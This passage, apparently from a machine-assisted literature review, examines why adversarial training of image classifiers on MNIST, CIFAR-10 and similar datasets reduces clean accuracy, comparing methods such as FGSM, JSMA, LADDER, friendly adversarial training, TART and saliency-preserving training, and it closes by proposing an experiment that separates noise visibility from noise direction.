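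Large noise can also make training fail for reasons unrelated to the gap. Shaeiri and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained from random weights learned almost nothing at ε above about 0.35. Networks that started from weights already trained at ε = 0.3 learned to resist noise of 0.4 within five epochs, and raising ε gradually from zero worked equally well. Networks can therefore resist noise this large, but ordinary training from random weights did not find such a solution.

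At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST digit into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Shaeiri and colleagues nevertheless found that networks seemed to learn at such values, so the attack used in training must have missed the images that would fool the networks most.

### Flat noise, specks and no noise

Zhou and colleagues compare FGSM and JSMA more directly. They trained networks on clean pictures and on altered ones made in advance, weighting the two equally in the loss. Unlike Combey and colleagues, they used colour pictures as well as MNIST. The colour pictures included photographs of faces from CelebA, which the network had to classify as smiling or not smiling.

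| Clean accuracy after training on | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 99.13% | 93.85% | 91.40% | 88.99% |
| FGSM pictures | 92.31% | 88.66% | 89.40% | 67.21% |
| JSMA pictures | 98.56% | 91.04% | 90.45% | 87.87% |
| LADDER pictures | 99.12% | 91.71% | 91.95% | 85.92% |

Training with FGSM lowered clean accuracy more than training with JSMA on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10 the drop was almost 22 points with FGSM and about one with JSMA. Zhou and colleagues did not match the two attacks for size or visibility. They give a step of 0.3 for FGSM, which on a 0–1 scale is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for photographs, so the CIFAR-10 pictures were probably badly degraded. The MNIST result also looks unusually poor, because other researchers kept clean accuracy at 97% or more with multi-step noise of 0.3. Something in Zhou and colleagues' training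 procedure must have added to the drop.

The LADDER method produces altered pictures without grain or specks. It takes the features that the network computes just before its last layer and moves them across the boundary between two classes. A second network, the generator, then turns the shifted features back into a picture.

If visible noise were the main cause of the loss, these smooth pictures should have done the least damage. They did on three datasets, and on CelebA clean accuracy rose by half a point. But on CIFAR-10 they lowered it by three points, more than JSMA's specks did. Zhou and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the difficulty of generating realistic CIFAR-10 pictures. This result also means that a picture can harm training without visible noise.

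### Noise that changes the right answer

If a change to an image is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, adversarial training still labels the image as a 3, and the decision boundary moves to fit the wrong label.

The decision boundary can move without visible noise. Some LADDER digits near the boundary between 2 and 3 are so ambiguous that people would struggle to name them. Zhou and colleagues consider such pictures useful because they fill in the region around the boundary. But their loss function uses the original label even for a picture that has become a clean-looking 3. The damage on MNIST was limited, with clean accuracy varying by only 1.56 points when they varied the strength of the change from barely perceptible to extreme.

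The digits that Sharif and colleagues edited by hand to mislead people are a clearer case. Training on such digits with their original labels would teach the network thousands of errors, even though they would look like ordinary handwriting.

Heavy FGSM noise can make a digit hard to read without changing its label. People in Harding and colleagues' study misread many digits with noise close to 0.4, but a network can learn to use the small remaining contrast. This may be why Shaeiri and colleagues' network kept its clean accuracy.

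To find out how many labels in a training set are wrong, researchers have to ask people what each picture shows, not whether it looks altered.

### Noise that goes far past the boundary

A perturbed image can keep its true label and still fall deep in the region that the network assigns to another class. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, think this is why adversarial training is hard. A multi-step attack keeps altering an image after the network has mislabelled it, so the network's internal features for altered images of one class can end up mixed with those for unaltered images of another. The network must then separate examples that it represents as nearly the same, a problem they call cross-over mixture.

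They checked this with a small network and two CIFAR-10 classes, projecting the outputs of one of the network's last layers onto two dimensions. Clean pictures formed separate groups. Pictures from a full 20-step attack were heavily mixed, and pictures from an attack that stopped at the first wrong label were much less mixed.

Friendly adversarial training uses this early stop, ending the attack at most τ steps after the first wrong label. If the attack never finds a wrong label, it runs for all its steps. As τ increased, clean accuracy kept falling, while robust accuracy rose and then levelled off above a τ of about 2. Most of the extra distance past the boundary therefore lowered clean accuracy and added little robustness.

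| Training of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| Friendly, ε = 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% |
| Friendly, ε = 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% |

With the early stop, doubling ε to 16/255 left clean accuracy almost the same as after standard training. In a separate test on a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues raised the training ε from 0.03 to 0.15. The early stop's advantage in clean accuracy grew with ε, and standard training failed above about 0.06, or 15/255.

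Their comparison has no ordinarily trained network, so it is not enough to support their conclusion that robustness need not compromise accuracy on clean pictures. Redgrave and Czajka trained a WideResNet of nearly the same design in the ordinary way, and it reached 93.55% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. They also got less encouraging results from friendly adversarial training. On the WideResNet, its clean accuracy was 83.50%, no better than the 83.85% from standard adversarial training, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 24.17%, compared with 45.52%. Redgrave and Czajka used the stronger AutoAttack and a different training schedule, either of which could account for part of the difference between the two papers' results.

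Stopping early also makes the noise fainter, since the attack takes fewer steps. Friendly adversarial training therefore changes both how far a picture goes past the boundary and how visible its noise is, so we cannot tell from its gains which of the two matters.

### Random noise of the same size

Training on random noise comes closer to separating the effect of the noise's visibility from the effect of its direction. If every pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the perturbation has the same L0, L1, L2 and L∞ size as FGSM's before clipping, but it isn't directed toward the decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks this way but did not publish the networks' clean accuracy.

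In Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, random noise lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points, while FGSM lowered it by 1.9. Random noise on single pixels lowered the clean accuracy of Herrmann and colleagues' vision transformer by only 0.2 points.

So random noise reduced clean accuracy much less than FGSM noise of the same size. But label leaking could explain a good part of FGSM's effect. The least-likely-label attack, which avoids label leaking, reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points more than random noise did, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Noise of equal size also may not be equally visible, because FGSM's noise has patterns that random noise lacks. None of these researchers asked people how visible the training noise was.

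Zhou and colleagues replaced LADDER's direction across the boundary with a random direction inside the network before the generator made each picture. Clean accuracy was then 98.99% on MNIST, 90.12% on SVHN and 91.05% on CelebA, which is between 0.1 and 1.6 points lower than LADDER's. Aiming at the boundary was therefore slightly better for clean accuracy than using a random direction. The result is hard to compare with FGSM because the method changes features, not pixels, but it is evidence against a simple rule that any push across the boundary does harm.

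### Excess margin and the surface of ordinary pictures

A picture's margin is its distance from the decision boundary. In the example with two classes and ε = 0.2, a threshold of 0.25 gives every picture a margin of 0.25, which is enough because it exceeds ε. Moving the threshold to 0.45 would raise the As' margin to 0.45, far more than necessary, and reduce the Bs' margin to 0.05. If the Bs varied a little, some would then fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

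Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argued in 2022 that adversarial training does something similar in deep networks, pushing the boundary too far away along certain directions and so lowering clean accuracy. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, reuse the 2022 paper's three-dimensional example, in which two classes form noisy rings, one inside the other, and also differ in height. Ordinary training reached 100% clean accuracy and 56% robust accuracy. Standard adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 77%, but the vertical margin grew without limit and clean accuracy fell to 92%.

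Yi and colleagues propose a reason for the excess. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and realistic pictures occupy a thin, curved surface among them. A small perturbation has a tangential part, which runs along this surface towards other realistic pictures, and a normal part, which points away from it. They argue that examples whose perturbations have a large normal part distort the decision boundary most, because training changes the boundary to classify examples correctly in a region where clean pictures never occur.

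For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, attack noise makes an estimated average angle of 74° with the surface. At that angle, only about 28% of the noise's length runs along the surface, so most of the noise points away from realistic pictures.

The TART method first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, to estimate the surface around each training picture. It then attacks every picture in a batch and measures the part of the noise tangential to that surface. It keeps the altered versions of the half with the larger tangential parts and returns the other half to their clean versions.

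| Training on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.72% | 0% |
| Standard adversarial | 81.53% | 35.89% |
| TART | 83.47% | 36.58% |

TART recovered 1.9 of the 9.2 points of clean accuracy that standard adversarial training had lost, and was slightly more robust. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy from 49.94% to 53.19% and left robust accuracy about the same.

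However, half of TART's training pictures are clean, while standard adversarial training alters every picture. Tsipras and colleagues raised clean accuracy by mixing in clean pictures, so this difference alone may explain some of TART's gain.

Yi and colleagues controlled for this in an experiment on artificial data. They placed points on a hemisphere, divided it into classes and embedded it in a space of 100 to 400 dimensions, so that they knew the surface exactly. TART trained on noisy versions of the quarter of points whose noise had the largest tangential part, and on clean versions of the quarter whose noise had the smallest. Reverse-TART did the opposite. Both used the same ε and the same share of clean points.

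TART had higher clean and robust accuracy in every setting. The gap in clean accuracy was sometimes tiny (97.8% against 97.6%) and sometimes large (82.1% against 70.5%). This is good evidence that the direction of noise can matter when its maximum size stays the same. But the evidence comes from a small network and a perfectly smooth surface, and visibility does not apply to abstract points.

Yi and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it adds little. It limits the difference between a classifier's errors on clean and altered inputs to four times the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how little two distributions overlap. The errors cannot differ by more than 1, so the limit is useless once the distance exceeds 0.25. Noise that moves pictures off the surface leaves almost no overlap, so the distance is close to 1.

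### How far the boundary has to move

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves a limit on how far the decision boundary moves. It compares the boundary of the most robust classifier for a given ε with that of the Bayes classifier, which picks the more common class at each point and so makes the fewest possible errors on clean inputs. Within any bounded region, the two boundaries are at most C√ε apart if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most Cε apart if it is smooth enough, where C is a constant that depends on the data.

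The result covers two classes and a classifier whose decision boundary can take any shape. It assumes that both classes have continuous densities and that there is some data everywhere, including between the classes. Near the Bayes boundary, the difference between the two densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary.

The example with all As at 0 and all Bs at 0.5 breaks these assumptions, but it fits them if each class instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centered at 0 for A and 0.5 for B. In one dimension, Morris and colleagues' condition for the robust boundary is that A's density at a distance ε below the threshold equals B's density at a distance ε above it, with each density weighted by that class's share of the data. Solving this equation gives the following thresholds.

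| ε | Most robust threshold | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.267 | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.278 | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.335 | 98.5% |
| 0.24 | 0.674 | 71% |

At small ε the boundary hardly moves, as expected from the theorem. Near ε = 0.25, half the distance between the centres, it suddenly moves past most of the Bs. Clean accuracy collapses at a much smaller ε than it had to when each class was a single point, because accurate and inaccurate thresholds are no longer tied.

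Limiting how far the decision boundary moves does not limit how much accuracy is lost. In the original example, moving the threshold from 0.25 to 0.45 does not reduce accuracy, but moving it from 0.45 to 0.55 reduces accuracy by 30 points. The theorem also gives no numerical value for C for pictures, so we cannot use it to determine whether 8/255 is small. In the smooth case, C typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and a picture has one dimension for every pixel value.

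Morris and colleagues extend the result to finite training sets, but it then requires far more examples than anyone could collect. Their rough minimum is 1/εᵈ for d dimensions, or around 10⁴⁷² images for MNIST digits at ε = 0.25. The assumption that there is data everywhere also conflicts with Yi and colleagues' description of a thin surface. The theorem is therefore best read as a reply to the claim that robustness always requires a large shift of the boundary. It does not explain the accuracy that real networks lose.

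### Noise that wipes out useful detail

Noise can also hurt accuracy by covering details that help identify a picture. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem describes the extreme case, in which an attack makes many weak features useless and the classifier learns to ignore them during training. Redgrave and Czajka tried to preserve such features in the parts of a picture that matter most.

Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training begins with a map that marks each pixel value as important or not. The trainer computes ordinary attack noise with ε at 8/255 and deletes it from the important values. For birds, one set of maps came from people's outlines of the bird, so all the noise was in the background. The other maps came from a network that had already had adversarial training, and they marked the smallest set of pixel values that accounted for at least half of the total gradient. In testing,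 attackers could alter every pixel.

Each cell below gives accuracy after standard adversarial training, then after the new method.

| Data and network | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.39% / 82.34% | 68.33% / 77.69% | 28.40% / 35.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 83.85% / 86.07% | 80.07% / 81.26% | 45.52% / 36.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 53.98% / 58.97% | 47.05% / 50.46% | 14.76% / 11.79% |
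| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 57.39% / 63.93% | 50.67% / 55.03% | 17.23% / 13.00% |
| Birds, ResNet50, people's maps | 34.63% / 52.28% | 27.79% / 42.65% | 4.59% / 5.04% |
| Birds, ResNet50, computed maps | 34.63% / 57.21% | 27.79% / 43.97% | 4.59% / 1.64% |

Clean accuracy rose in every row, by 2 to 23 points, and accuracy under the faintest attack also rose in every row. But robust accuracy at 8/255 fell in four of the six rows, including a nine-point drop for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The title's claim that the method improves both clean and robust accuracy holds only for weak attacks or for certain networks. One would expect these results if the networks had gone back to using fragile details on the object itself.

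The bird results with people's maps are the most informative about visibility. The background kept its full-strength noise, even in smooth areas such as the sky, where noise is easiest to see. Clean accuracy still rose by almost 18 points once the bird was free of noise. This suggests that the location of the noise strongly affects learning, and that noise is not necessarily most harmful where people see it best.

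Yet the method also reduces the total amount of noise, and Redgrave and Czajka did not compare it with maps that protect an equal number of randomly chosen pixels. They tested an earlier method, PART, which does nearly the opposite and reduces noise outside the regions that the network relies on. PART raised the same network's clean accuracy on the birds from 34.63% to 46.68%, but it lowered clean accuracy for both networks on CIFAR-100. Reducing noise, wherever it is, may therefore explain part of the gain on the birds, but it can't be a general explanation.

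### The missing experiment

To find out whether visibility itself matters, researchers would have to train networks on sets of pictures in which people detect the noise equally often, and vary only its direction.

One set could contain FGSM noise computed for the least likely label, which avoids label leaking. A second could use the same noise patterns but give each picture a pattern computed for a different picture. This keeps the texture of the noise but largely destroys its match with the picture, as turning the noise upside down did in the experiment on hurried viewers. A third could use random noise. The researchers would measure how much the noise in each set raises the network's loss, because noise made for one picture may still push another towards the boundary.

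They would then adjust the strength of each kind of noise until people detected all three at the same rate, for example 20% in one round of training and 80% in another. People should see each picture alone and without a time limit, and half of the pictures should be clean so that guessing shows up as false alarms. A rate based on 1,000 independent answers has a margin of error of about three percentage points, though answers from the same person are not fully independent. Three kinds of noise at two levels would need 6,000 answers, and the clean pictures another 6,000. Redgrave and Czajka collected 16,500 answers in their survey, so this number is manageable.

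The noise also changes as the network learns, so the survey would need pictures from several stages of training. At each stage, a separate group of people should name what the pictures show, and the researchers should remove any picture whose label no longer fits. The networks would need the same starting weights, the same share of clean pictures and several runs each, since many of the differences reported so far are less than one percentage point.

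If visible noise is the cause, all three sets should lower clean accuracy by about the same amount, and by more at 80% detection than at 20%. The matched FGSM noise should lower it the most if direction is the cause, and random noise should lower it little even when almost everyone can see it. Adding maps that protect either the object or an equally large part of the background would test the role of useful detail in the same way. JSMA would need a separate comparison between white specks on the pixels it selects and equally noticeable specks at random positions.
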